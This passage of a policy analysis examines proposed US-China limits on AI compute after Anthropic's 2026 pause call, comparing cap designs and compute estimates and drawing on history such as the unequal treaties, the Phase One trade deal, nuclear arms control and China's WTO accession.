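In June 2026, Anthropic called for the world's leading AI developers to slow down or pause together if each could verify that the others had done so. It considered American and Chinese participation essential. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), an analysis by five researchers in Shanghai, expresses skepticism about both the plan and Anthropic's motive.

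Their practical objections resemble R Street's. They argue that developers can train models covertly in private data centers, and that outsiders can hardly detect a new algorithm. A pause would not cover thousands of smaller companies, laboratories and open-source groups, and the technology would advance several generations while diplomats negotiated.

Events have partly borne out the last point. MIRI's drafters concentrated on training because, in August 2025, it was not clear that existing models could do much of the research that leads to superintelligence. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adopted, according to company figures that the Fudan University researchers cite. Writing code is still far from doing independent research, but a treaty signed now might have to restrict how companies use their existing models, which Scher and colleagues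 say would take more invasive controls.

The researchers also question Anthropic's motives, noting that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days before its call. They cite a report that the company sent engineers to help the US National Security Agency design offensive cyber operations. Some American critics were just as suspicious. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, suggested that Anthropic wanted the government to protect its market position. OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, argued that elected governments, rather than any one company, should set the pace of AI development.

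The researchers also say that "no state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities". That would rule out even limits negotiated by governments, where Chinese suspicion of Anthropic's motives would matter less. The researchers propose no compute limits of their own.

Beijing's reaction to Amodei's September essay was sharper. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China, KPBS reported. Both were responding to a proposal that would have kept the chip controls in place, so their reactions are weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to equal limits with chip relief. Chinese leaders have themselves warned of AI's dangers, and Xi has called for a global governance framework.

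Even equal limits could meet resistance from the Chinese military. McGuire reports that leading strategists in the People's Liberation Army describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they believe the Soviet Union declined partly because it made concessions to Washington.

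## How would different caps divide computing power between the two countries?

A ceiling on China alone, a freeze on both countries, or a fixed ratio between them would preserve the American lead in compute, while an equal ceiling could erase it. Some of these caps would hardly affect American companies, because negotiators can set a limit on both countries that is above anything one of them plans to build.

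### What each country has

The United States has roughly seven times as much AI compute as China. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. It based these shares on customs records and production data. It also estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. If the same shares held then, the United States had about 14 million of the 20 million sold and China about 2 million.

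Those totals are already out of date. The computing power of all AI chips ever sold grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that pace, the American stock would have passed 20 million by then and the Chinese stock 3 million. The gap is also widening. The American share of new compute rose from 60–63 percent in 2022–2024 to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter citing Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make chips worth 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia.

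Nobody knows China's total computing power with much precision. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, added up the chips that Chinese companies get through every channel.

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
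| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A colleague who worked backwards from the demand for Chinese models also arrived at 2.8 million. The match is only limited support for that figure, because the result depends heavily on the share of China's hardware assumed to be busy at any moment. Changing that share by one percentage point moves the total by about 186,000. For smuggling, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher central estimate of 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

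The true figure could now be much higher. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute, and that the rented clusters suitable for training the most advanced models equal about 1.2 million H100s. If those clusters are all that China rents, its total compute equals about 6 million H100s.

### Five caps on the same starting point

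Suppose the United States has 10 million H100-equivalents and China has 2 million. These are round numbers, a little below what the two countries probably had at the end of 2025. Without an agreement, the United States doubles its stock to 20 million, which would take about nine months at the recent pace, and China adds 1 million by itself. Also suppose that each imported chip counts as one H100, as an H200 does, and that China can get enough chips to reach its cap.

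| Millions of H100-equivalents, US : China | At signing, after first deliveries and removals | When the US would have doubled | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 10 : 2 | 20 : 3 | 6.7 to 1 |
| Chinese ceiling of 3 million, with 1 million imported chips | 10 : 3 | 20 : 3 | 6.7 to 1 |
| Equal ceiling of 5 million | 5 : 2 | 5 : 5 | 1 to 1 |
| Freeze at current levels | 10 : 2 | 10 : 2 | 5 to 1 |
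| Fixed ratio of 5 to 1 | 10 : 2 | 20 : 4 | 5 to 1 |
| Equal growth, up to 100 percent | 10 : 2 | 20 : 4 | 5 to 1 |

**A Chinese ceiling.** The imported chips temporarily cut the American lead from 5 to 1 to 3.3 to 1. By the time the United States has doubled its computing power, China has 3 million, the same as without a deal, though it got there sooner. With the chips and no ceiling, China would have had 4 million, and the final ratio would have been 5 to 1. The ceiling matters more with each further American doubling, and the next one would make the ratio 13 to 1.

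A shipment of 1 million H200s would exceed Huawei's expected output for all of 2026. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) gives 1 million as the most that the January rule on H200 sales could allow, but Phillips-Robins and Tan put the maximum at 2 million. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

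Whether a ceiling of 3 million H100-equivalents leaves room for imports depends on how much computing power China already has. By ChinaTalk's lowest estimate, China could add 1.2 million H100-equivalents. By its highest, China would have to shut down 1.8 million before importing any, unless the ceiling excluded chips rented abroad.

Under an equal ceiling, American companies would have to remove 5 million H100-equivalents, half of what they have, while China could add 3 million. China's own additions would bring it to a total of only 3 million in the period the table covers, so it would need another 2 million from abroad to reach parity. Those could come from the chips removed from American data centers, which would give Washington some control over how quickly the American lead disappeared.

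More recent estimates imply larger cuts. If the United States had about 23 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, a ceiling of 5 million would have required it to remove 18 million, nearly four-fifths of its stock. Any ceiling written as a number will require larger cuts as stocks grow during negotiations.

Under a **freeze**, both countries would stay at their current computing power. The United States would give up 10 million H100-equivalents of growth and China would give up 1 million, but the United States would keep a 5-to-1 lead. Chip relief would be worth less to China than under a higher ceiling because every imported chip would have to replace an existing one.

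Negotiators would also have to agree on what "current levels" were, and each government would have a stake in the answer. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's April article cites a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOPs (10¹⁵ operations a second each) at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the official meant 16-bit arithmetic, and about 800,000 if he meant 8-bit. Both figures are far below ChinaTalk's 2.8 million, although the official may not have counted smuggled chips or those rented abroad. If a treaty froze China at a declared 1.6 million when it had 2.8 million, Beijing would have to remove, disclose or hide the other 1.2 million.

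Under a **fixed ratio**, China's ceiling would be one-fifth of the American stock. When the United States reached 20 million, China could have 4 million, and the gap would have grown from 8 million to 16 million. Representative Moolenaar's proposed ratio of 10 to 1 would be a much tighter treaty rule. China would have to cut its stock to 1 million at signing and could not get back to 2 million until the American stock had doubled.

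A ratio written this way restricts only China. A stricter version would also forbid the United States from having more than five times China's compute. American companies could then double their compute only if China doubled its own, and China's chipmakers might not be able to make enough chips for that. Washington would therefore have a reason to sell China chips so that American companies could keep building.

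**Equal growth rates.** Equal growth limits would give the same result as a fixed ratio if both countries used their full allowance, but not if China fell short. Suppose China can add only 1 million in the first period and reaches 3 million, while the United States reaches 20 million. In the next period, a growth limit of 100 percent would let China reach 6 million and the United States 40 million. A fixed ratio would let China reach 8 million. A growth limit therefore makes any shortfall permanent, unless the treaty allows a country to carry unused growth forward. This is a greater risk for China because export controls and a shortage of memory hold back its chip production.

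### Training thresholds work differently

A threshold limits the operations in one training run and leaves the number of chips alone. An H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days,

or 29,000 H100s for 100 days. This assumes 16-bit arithmetic. The H100's peak is twice as high with 8-bit numbers, at 1,979 trillion operations a second according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so a developer who trained entirely in 8-bit at the same efficiency would need half as many chips.

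Comparing two data centers shows which country could reach each threshold. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest. That percentage implies that Colossus 2 would have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

| Training threshold | H100s needed for a 100-day run | Time at Horinger | Time at Colossus 2 |
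|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 4 days | 6 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 36 days | 2.5 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 1 year | 25 days |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 2.9 million | 10 years | 8 months |

The times for Horinger are probably too short. Epoch AI warns that Huawei's chips run further below their rated speed than Nvidia's do because Huawei's software is less mature.

A threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP would restrict the leading developers in both countries. MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ would also restrict many smaller organizations, since a company could reach it by running 290 H100s for 100 days. A threshold of 10²⁷ would mainly restrict American companies and those Chinese companies that rent large clusters abroad. In April, ChinaTalk doubted that rented chips were much use for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. By November, it counted them as a third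 of the compute that China can use to train its most advanced models. A threshold of 10²⁸ would not require China to give up anything for now, because a 100-day run of that size would take more than the 2 million chips in the example.

An equal threshold can thus limit only the United States if it is high enough. The effect would fade as data centers grew. The record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the largest possible run would grow tenfold in about two years, and companies that had never come near the threshold would start reaching it.

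Thresholds also do little to limit how much research a company does. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and split them about evenly between research and serving users. The research half could carry out 29 training runs at once, each lasting 100 days and using just under 10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold at that level would stop the company from using all of that compute to train one model, but the company could still test many ideas.

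### Why a cap on chips would not fix capability

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. The pace is uncertain, but if the compute needed for a given result halved every eight months, it would fall to an eighth after two years. A stock frozen at 2 million chips could then do training work that would take 16 million today, or 8 million if each halving took a year. A training-compute threshold would weaken in the same way. At the eight-month pace, a run of 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP could, after two years, produce a model that now needs 10²⁶.

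A cap might slow algorithmic progress, because researchers use a lot of compute to test new algorithms. But a treaty meant to keep models below a certain level of ability would still need to lower its compute limits regularly. Each time, both governments would have to agree on how much algorithms had improved, and the companies with the best evidence would rather keep it secret.

Better algorithms that spread to both countries raise what each can do without changing the ratio between them, while distillation helps whoever is behind. *United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would give a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets Chinese companies recover roughly half of it. Since 16-fold is four doublings, each doubling of the ratio would add about three months. Moving from a 5-to-1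 ratio to parity would then shorten the American lead by seven or eight months before distillation, and by perhaps four after it. The estimate is secondhand, and the ratio in training compute may not match the ratio in total chips. Still, it suggests that large changes in the table's ratios would produce much smaller changes in the gap between the two countries' models.

H100-equivalents, the unit of measurement, also leave out memory, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes them as an imperfect proxy. World capacity for running automated agents, which work through long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) attributes most of the difference to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In Epoch AI's model, one of these chips, the GB300, has eight times the capacity of an H200 for running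 agents.

This matters most for a freeze. If a GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, the figure ChinaTalk gives for the related B200, a country could swap 1 million H200s for 400,000 GB300s without raising its total. Its capacity for running agents would roughly triple in theory, but the practical gain might be smaller, because in one test with a real model the GB300 reached only about half its predicted speed. American companies could make such replacements every year, while Chinese companies could do so only if the deal also gave them newer chips than the H200. A freeze in H100-equivalents could therefore leave the official ratio at 5 to 1 while the American lead in running models kept growing.

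The same unit understates what China already has in H20s. Chinese companies have bought about 1.5 million of them, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, even though ChinaTalk says each is arguably better than an H100 at running models. Counting each H20 as one H100 would add nearly 1.3 million to China's total and could push it over a ceiling of 3 million.

National totals also reveal little about who uses the chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Under an equal cap of 5 million, they could in principle keep all of them if Google, Meta and everyone else in the country were limited to the remainder. China could likewise concentrate its chips in one or two laboratories. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* argues that this would be difficult because Chinese companies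 compete so hard with one another, but a cap would give Beijing a stronger reason to try.

### Which caps would the United States notice?

A cap is truly mutual only if it stops American companies from building computing power they would otherwise have built. In the example, the equal ceiling leaves them with 5 million H100-equivalents instead of 20 million, and the freeze leaves them with 10 million. The fixed ratio doesn't reduce their total unless it also limits the American side. An equal growth limit of 100 percent doesn't reduce it either, since they were going to double anyway, but a lower limit would. At 20 percent, the United States would stop at 12 million and China at 2.4 million.

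Only the equal ceiling in the table leaves the two countries level, so an American government that wants to stay ahead will reject it. A ceiling on China alone helps the American lead most over time, but Beijing gets only an early delivery of chips in return. Of these designs, only the freeze greatly reduces American companies' growth and still leaves them well ahead. It would have to limit replacement chips too, or the United States would regain some of the computing power it gave up as better chips replaced old ones.

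## Do limits on China alone resemble the unequal treaties?

A deal that capped only China's compute would resemble the unequal treaties, which foreign powers forced on China from 1842 onward, in two ways. Only China would accept limits, and it would need a foreign government's consent to change them. But China would not be under threat of war, and it would get chips in return. Chinese leaders have also accepted lopsided terms that they could present as equal, most recently in a 2020 trade agreement with Trump. They have refused any such bargain over nuclear weapons, though, and may well see compute the same way.

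### What the treaties took from China

Britain went to war with China in 1839 after a Chinese commissioner seized and destroyed British merchants' opium. By August 1842 British warships had reached Nanjing, where Chinese negotiators signed a treaty aboard one of them. China ceded Hong Kong Island, opened five ports to British traders and agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars, part of it for the opium. Britain's main obligation was to stop fighting and withdraw its forces as the money arrived.

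Further agreements in 1843 gave British officials the power to try British subjects accused of crimes in China, a privilege known as extraterritoriality. The agreements also entitled Britain to any new concession that China made to another country. The United States and France obtained similar treaties in 1844 without fighting for them.

The treaties fixed China's import duties at about 5 percent, and China could not raise them without foreign consent. Most of the duties were set amounts of silver, so the real rate fell as prices rose. China could not use tariffs to protect new industries until about 1930, when Japan became the last major power to recognize its right to set its own tariffs.

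China lost more in later defeats. In 1895 Japan took Taiwan and an indemnity of 200 million taels (a tael was about 37 grams of silver). After foreign armies put down the Boxer uprising, a 1901 protocol required China to pay another 450 million taels over 39 years and to let foreign troops guard the route from Beijing to the sea. Chinese nationalists popularized the name "unequal treaties" in the 1920s. The United States and Britain gave up their extraterritorial rights in treaties signed on January 11, 1943, when China was their ally against Japan, but Britain kept Hong Kong until 1997.

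### What makes a treaty unequal?

Scholars have never agreed on one definition of an unequal treaty. They usually ask whether a stronger country coerced a weaker one, whether the obligations were reciprocal, and whether the weaker country lost powers that a sovereign state normally keeps. The Treaty of Nanjing was unequal on all three counts. Coercion is harder to judge in the American treaty of 1844. The United States had not fought China, but the Chinese officials who signed the treaty had just seen what Britain's navy could do.

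International law sets a narrower test. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, a treaty is void if one side procured it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. Lopsided terms alone don't void a treaty. During the negotiations, 19 countries proposed that economic and political pressure should also be grounds for voiding a treaty. They withdrew the proposal after Western governments objected, and the conference condemned such pressure in a separate declaration.

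China joined the convention in 1997, while the United States signed it but never ratified it. A compute deal would therefore be valid even if export controls had pushed Beijing into signing. But even a valid deal might not last. When the Communists took power in 1949, they announced that they would review their predecessors' treaties and decide which to recognize, revise or abolish. A later Chinese government could similarly denounce a compute deal it considered humiliating.

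### How Chinese leaders use the history

In March 2021, American and Chinese diplomats held a hostile meeting in Alaska. Nobody there asked China to sign anything, but the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, posted a photograph of the meeting beside one of the signing of the 1901 protocol. At the party's centenary on July 1, Xi traced China's "intense humiliation" to the Opium War and said that the Chinese people would "never allow any foreign force to bully, oppress, or subjugate us".

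Chinese officials usually reserve the phrase "unequal treaties" for old disputes over territory. In March 1972, China's UN ambassador, Huang Hua, wrote that the question of Hong Kong was a product of such treaties and that China would settle it when conditions were ripe.

On chips, Chinese officials use other words. Hass's *China Projects Confidence in the Face of Trump's Tariff Storm* quotes Xi's complaint in March 2023 that Western countries were practicing "all-round containment and suppression" of China. By 2025 Xi was saying that China was "not afraid of any unjust suppression". Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in March 2025 that outside suppression of Chinese chipmaking had only encouraged innovation. After Washington restricted chip rentals in November 2026, the Commerce Ministry promised to defend China's "sovereignty, security, and development interests", according to Tom's Hardware's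 *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*. Later that week Xi told Trump that the relationship now rested on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026).

No Chinese official appears to have called an AI control or a proposed compute limit an unequal treaty. Officials have had little reason to, since Washington has not offered China a compute treaty. But their complaints about suppression resemble the older grievance over the unequal treaties, and they could easily make the comparison if an American draft limited only China.

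### A compute deal under the three tests

Whether export controls amount to coercion depends on the starting point. Americans can describe chip relief as an offer, because China can't buy Nvidia's best chips today and could buy better ones if it signed a deal. Chinese officials can start from early 2022, when Nvidia could still sell China its best chips without a license. By that comparison, the US cut off access to the chips and now wants concessions for restoring some of it.

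The November rule makes the Chinese version more persuasive. Washington issued it three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to ChinaTalk, it covers foreign data centers that give Chinese companies access to computing power equivalent to more than about 760 H100s, and existing providers have ninety days to obtain licenses. If American negotiators proposed to relax this rule in return for a cap, they would be offering relief from pressure that Washington had only just applied.

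Even so, China has a power to refuse that the Qing dynasty lacked in 1842. When Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 percent in April 2025, Beijing raised its own tariffs and restricted exports of the rare earth magnets that American carmakers need. Within weeks the Trump administration proposed talks in Geneva, and Hass found that Chinese experts widely believed China's countermeasures had made Trump retreat. After winning that contest, China could hardly claim that it was forced to sign an agreement limiting its compute.

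Mutual caps would leave China under much the same pressure to agree, since Washington would be withholding the same chips. But Chinese leaders could more easily say they had negotiated freely if the United States also accepted limits, because countries that dictate terms rarely limit themselves.

The two deals differ much more on reciprocity. A one-sided deal would give China chips but no matching limit on American compute, and a president could withdraw the export licenses at any time. Washington could reduce the imbalance by making the supply of chips an obligation under the agreement. Mutual caps would be reciprocal in practice only if the American cap was low enough to restrict American compute.

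Of the unequal treaties' terms, the fixed tariff most closely resembles the loss of sovereign powers under a one-sided cap. The cap would similarly prevent China from deciding how large one of its industries could grow, and China would need American consent to raise it. A cap fixed at a number of H100-equivalents would also become more restrictive in practice as the rest of the world built more data centers, much as duties set in silver lost value when prices rose.

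Every arms control treaty restricts what a government may do, and governments sign them anyway. The Treaty of Nanjing made China give up territory and had no exit clause, whereas a compute agreement would probably let China withdraw after notice, as MIRI's draft does. The resemblance would also depend on how much authority foreign inspectors had inside Chinese data centers. Under mutual caps, each country would need the other's consent to raise its own limit.

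### The trade talks that failed in 2019

Beijing objected to unbalanced terms in the trade war that Trump began in 2018. By May 2019 the two governments had a draft agreement, and Washington accused China of going back on its commitments. On May 10 the United States raised tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods from 10 to 25 percent.

Vice Premier Liu He, China's chief negotiator, denied the accusation and named three remaining differences. He wanted the United States to remove all the tariffs it had added during the trade war, and he thought it was asking China to buy too many American goods. He also wanted the text to be more balanced, and said that "every country has its own dignity", according to Caixin Global's *No Breakdown in US-China Trade Talks, China's Top Trade Negotiator Says* (2019). China Daily's *Top negotiator* reported that he called the differences "major issues of principle"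 on which China could not make concessions. A commentary in China-US Focus went further and called the American text biased and "disrespectful to China's dignity".

The government repeated the position in a white paper that June, which the USC US-China Institute has reproduced. In it, Beijing accused Washington of backtracking and described its retaliatory tariffs as a defense of "national dignity" (China Daily, *China's Position on the China-US Economic and Trade Consultations*).

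There are signs that party leaders had overruled Liu. He arrived in Washington for the May talks without his earlier title of special envoy. Jamestown Foundation's *What Derailed the U.S.-China Trade Talks* reads this as a possible sign that he had conceded more than the leaders would accept. If so, party leaders can still reject a deal that Chinese negotiators consider tolerable. But the two sides were disputing tariffs and purchases as well as wording, so the breakdown does not show that concerns about dignity alone would have stopped an agreement.

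### The lopsided agreement of 2020

Eight months later, on January 15, 2020, Liu signed the Phase One agreement, which placed most of the duties on China. Zhou and Gao (2020), in *US-China Phase One Deal*, found truly equal commitments in only one of its seven main chapters.

| Chapter | What China promised | What the United States promised |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | Stronger protection and harsher penalties, to match existing American practice | Little or nothing new |
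| Technology transfer | Not to force foreign companies to hand over technology | The same, though it had no such practice |
| Food and farm goods | Easier entry for a long list of American products | No better access for Chinese products |
| Financial services | Fewer limits on foreign ownership and licenses | To consider Chinese companies' applications quickly |
| Currency | To avoid manipulation and publish data | The same |
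| Purchases | At least $200 billion more American goods and services over two years | To help make the goods available |
| Disputes | A shared procedure | The same procedure |

Four of the seven chapters thus put nearly all the duties on China. The currency chapter was equal partly because it required so little. CSIS's *What's Inside the U.S.-China Phase One Deal?* points out that both countries had already made the same promises to the G20 and the International Monetary Fund. Other passages were one-sided even on rules that bind both countries. Rhodium Group's *Phase 1 the Good, the Bad and the Missing* quotes an annex on farm subsidies in which China promises to respect its World Trade Organization (WTO) obligations and the United States reserves its right to bring cases against China.

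China had to exceed its 2017 purchases of American manufactured goods, farm products, energy and services by $76.7 billion in 2020 and $123.3 billion in 2021. The United States made no matching promise to buy from China.

The dispute procedure shows how identical rules can favor one side. A government that believed the other had broken the agreement could, after consultations, impose a penalty of its choosing. If the other government accepted that the penalty was in good faith, it could not retaliate. Otherwise, its remedy was to leave the agreement. Zhou and Gao expected the United States to impose most of the penalties because it had so few duties to break. A one-sided compute deal with a snapback clause would work in much the same way. Washington could restore its chip controls whenever it suspected a breach, while China would have no American limit to enforce.

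The text also didn't mention tariff relief, which China wanted most. Washington separately halved its tariff on $120 billion of goods to 7.5 percent and canceled planned increases, according to a summary on the contracts website Law Insider. It kept tariffs on $360 billion of Chinese goods as leverage for a second agreement, as McLarty Associates' *US Maintains Tariff Leverage in Phase One Trade Deal with China* (2020) notes.

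Liu had therefore given way on much of what he had called principle the previous May. Most of the tariffs stayed, the purchases China agreed to make were very large, and most of the obligations began "China shall". But Beijing kept control of its economic model. China made no commitment to major structural reforms, according to Covington's *U.S.-China "Phase One" Trade Deal* (2020).

The government presented all this as an agreement between equals. When the text was settled in December 2019, Beijing said negotiators had worked on the basis of equality and mutual respect. Liu called the signed deal "win-win", and the state news agency Xinhua saw in it "a more reasonable approach" to managing differences. State television broadcast the ceremony live. But the Chinese text appeared more than eight hours after the signing, and supportive editorials gave few details of what it contained, according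 to Zhou, Bermingham and Leng's *China hails phase one trade war deal signing*. The South China Morning Post's *The US and China have a trade deal* reported that state media had also been unusually quiet about the deal before the signing. Chinese leaders signed the deal even though they apparently knew that its details would be hard to celebrate.

Chinese officials now remember the deal as one that Washington broke. The State Council Information Office's *China's Position on Some Issues Concerning China-US Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) says that China "scrupulously honored" the agreement despite the pandemic, while the United States kept tightening export controls and violated its obligations. The first claim overstates China's compliance, since China bought far less than it had promised. But the complaint about export controls would complicate any compute negotiation, because Chinese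 officials believe they have already accepted written obligations from Trump and then watched the technology restrictions grow.

### Why Beijing refuses nuclear limits

Nuclear arms control is a closer comparison, because a compute cap would also limit a capability that both governments consider vital to their security. In *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control*, Hiim and Trøan (2021) studied a decade of Chinese writing on the subject and found that many strategists see American proposals as a trap to lock in US superiority and weaken China's ability to retaliate after an attack. Even before Trump took office, Chinese experts dismissed President Obama's talk of a world without nuclear weapons as hollow and feared that greater transparency would mainly help the United States find China's missiles.

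American officials have sometimes fed these suspicions. In 2020, while trying to bring China into negotiations, Trump's arms control envoy, Marshall Billingslea, said that the United States knew how to "spend the adversary into oblivion".

Hiim and Trøan concluded that China was unlikely to accept a cap on its arsenal even in exchange for American reductions, unless the cap was very high. They thought Washington might also have to negotiate over missile defense, because Chinese strategists fear that the United States could destroy most of China's missiles in a first strike and intercept the rest.

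China's arsenal has since grown from an estimated low 200s of warheads to more than 600. The United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*. Beijing still says both countries must make substantial cuts before asking China to accept limits. On November 19, 2026, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date and announced no talks on cutting arsenals, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported. That promise might not hold, since China suspended nuclear talks with Washington in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

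### The 2025 white paper

China set out its official position in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, which the State Council Information Office published in November 2025. It was the government's third white paper on the subject, after those of 1995 and 2005. Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* notes that, unlike the earlier two, the new one has a full chapter on emerging fields, covering outer space, cyberspace and AI.

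The white paper's principles would rule out most one-sided deals, although it contains neither the phrase "unequal treaties" nor any proposal to limit compute. The government says that "discriminatory and exclusive rules" written by blocs of countries cannot replace universal ones, and it opposes using export controls "as a tool for decoupling". It also claims that every country has a right to develop AI for peaceful purposes. Beijing could argue that a cap on China alone is discriminatory and that chip relief only restores a right China should never have lost.

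On nuclear weapons, Beijing wants the countries with the largest arsenals to make "drastic and substantive reductions" first, with the others joining "when conditions are ripe". It has not applied this principle to compute, but if it did, the United States would have to cut first. Of the caps compared earlier, only the equal ceiling would require that, and it is the cap Washington is least likely to accept.

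The same document is more encouraging about verification. China reports that it had accepted 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, more than any other member, with 508 at civilian industrial sites. It also supports adding verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. Both treaties apply the same rules to every member. On nuclear transparency, however, Beijing says that each country should decide what to disclose and that intentions matter more than numbers. A compute cap would depend on how many chips China had and where they were.

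Chinese proposals on military AI also put the same duties on both countries. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University recommends that the United States and China consider promising not to attack each other's AI systems for commanding nuclear forces. He also suggests that they explore a ban on uncrewed platforms carrying nuclear weapons. Neither step would limit how much compute a country could have.

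At the APEC summit in November 2025, Xi promoted a world organization for AI cooperation that would make the technology a "public good", Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reported. Hiim and Trøan had suggested that China finds a broad initiative harder to reject than a demand from Washington, because it does not want to look isolated. Beijing might therefore be more willing to join a compute agreement open to other countries, but Trump opposes global AI regulation and would probably dislike that format.

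### A real constraint or a bargaining tool?

The memory of the treaties is not a firm constraint, since Beijing signed the Phase One trade deal and settled its border with Russia. Russia took about a million square kilometers of Chinese territory in treaties of 1858 and 1860 that China calls unequal, and China left nearly all of it in Russian hands in border agreements of 1991 and 2004. China also denounced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory for years, because it allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. China joined in 1992 as one of the five, and it now defends the treaty's authority.

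These cases suggest that Chinese leaders use the history when it helps them and leave it aside when they want an agreement. Their control over the press makes this easier, as the late release of the Chinese text of Phase One showed.

But the complaint deserves to be taken seriously. Hiim and Trøan warn that American pressure can backfire because giving in is politically difficult for Chinese leaders. Xi has also spent years telling the public that nobody can bully China any longer. If he accepted American inspectors and a compute limit that applied only to China, his critics in the party could easily compare the deal to the unequal treaties.

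Phase One was also easier for Beijing to explain than a compute cap would be. Its purchase targets lasted two years, and Liu told reporters that other trading partners would get the same concessions. Beijing could describe the new access as part of its own policy of opening up, much as it had when it joined the WTO, but it can't describe a limit on its data centers that way.

Beijing could describe a compute limit as a safety measure, since Xi says that AI must remain under human control. That explanation would be far more convincing for mutual caps. The United States has more compute and more capable models, so a safety rule that left it free to add compute would be hard to defend to anyone in China.

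China's interests explain its record better than humiliation does. Beijing accepted one-sided obligations on soybeans, patents and bank licenses, but refused limits on its nuclear arsenal while it was still far behind. Its efforts to replace Nvidia's chips, even when it could buy them, suggest that it sees compute as more like the arsenal than like soybeans. Careful wording could spare Xi an embarrassing comparison to the unequal treaties, and American negotiators should offer it. But if China expected to reach the compute limit within a few years, balanced wording would not make up for the data centers it could no longer build.

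## Why did China accept one-sided terms to join the WTO in 2001?

China joined the WTO in December 2001 under stricter rules than other members faced. Its leaders accepted them because membership offered secure export markets and helped them push through reforms they already wanted. Most of the harshest rules also had end dates. A compute cap would offer few of these benefits, so the WTO deal is a weak precedent for limits on China alone.

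### Rules for China alone

Most newcomers to the WTO sign a short standard agreement. Qin (2003), in *"WTO-Plus" Obligations and Their Implications for the World Trade Organization Legal System*, found that the main text was at most two pages for each of the other 15 governments that had joined since 1995. China's was 11 pages, plus nine annexes and 143 paragraphs from a separate report. China had to promise, for example, to translate all its trade laws into English, French or Spanish within 90 days, which no other member had to do. Qin thought China was almost certain to break some of these promises.

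The heaviest special duties are in the Accession Protocol, the treaty text in the WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001).

| Provision | Effect on China | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Section 15, anti-dumping | Other members could disregard Chinese prices when calculating duties | December 2016 for the main clause |
| Section 15, subsidies | Other members could measure Chinese subsidies against foreign prices | None |
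| Section 16, product safeguard | Other members could restrict a surge in imports of one Chinese product | December 2013 |
| Section 18, transitional review | WTO bodies reviewed China's compliance yearly for eight years, then once more | 2011 at the latest |
| Paragraph 11.3, export duties | China had to abolish taxes on exports, except for listed products | None |

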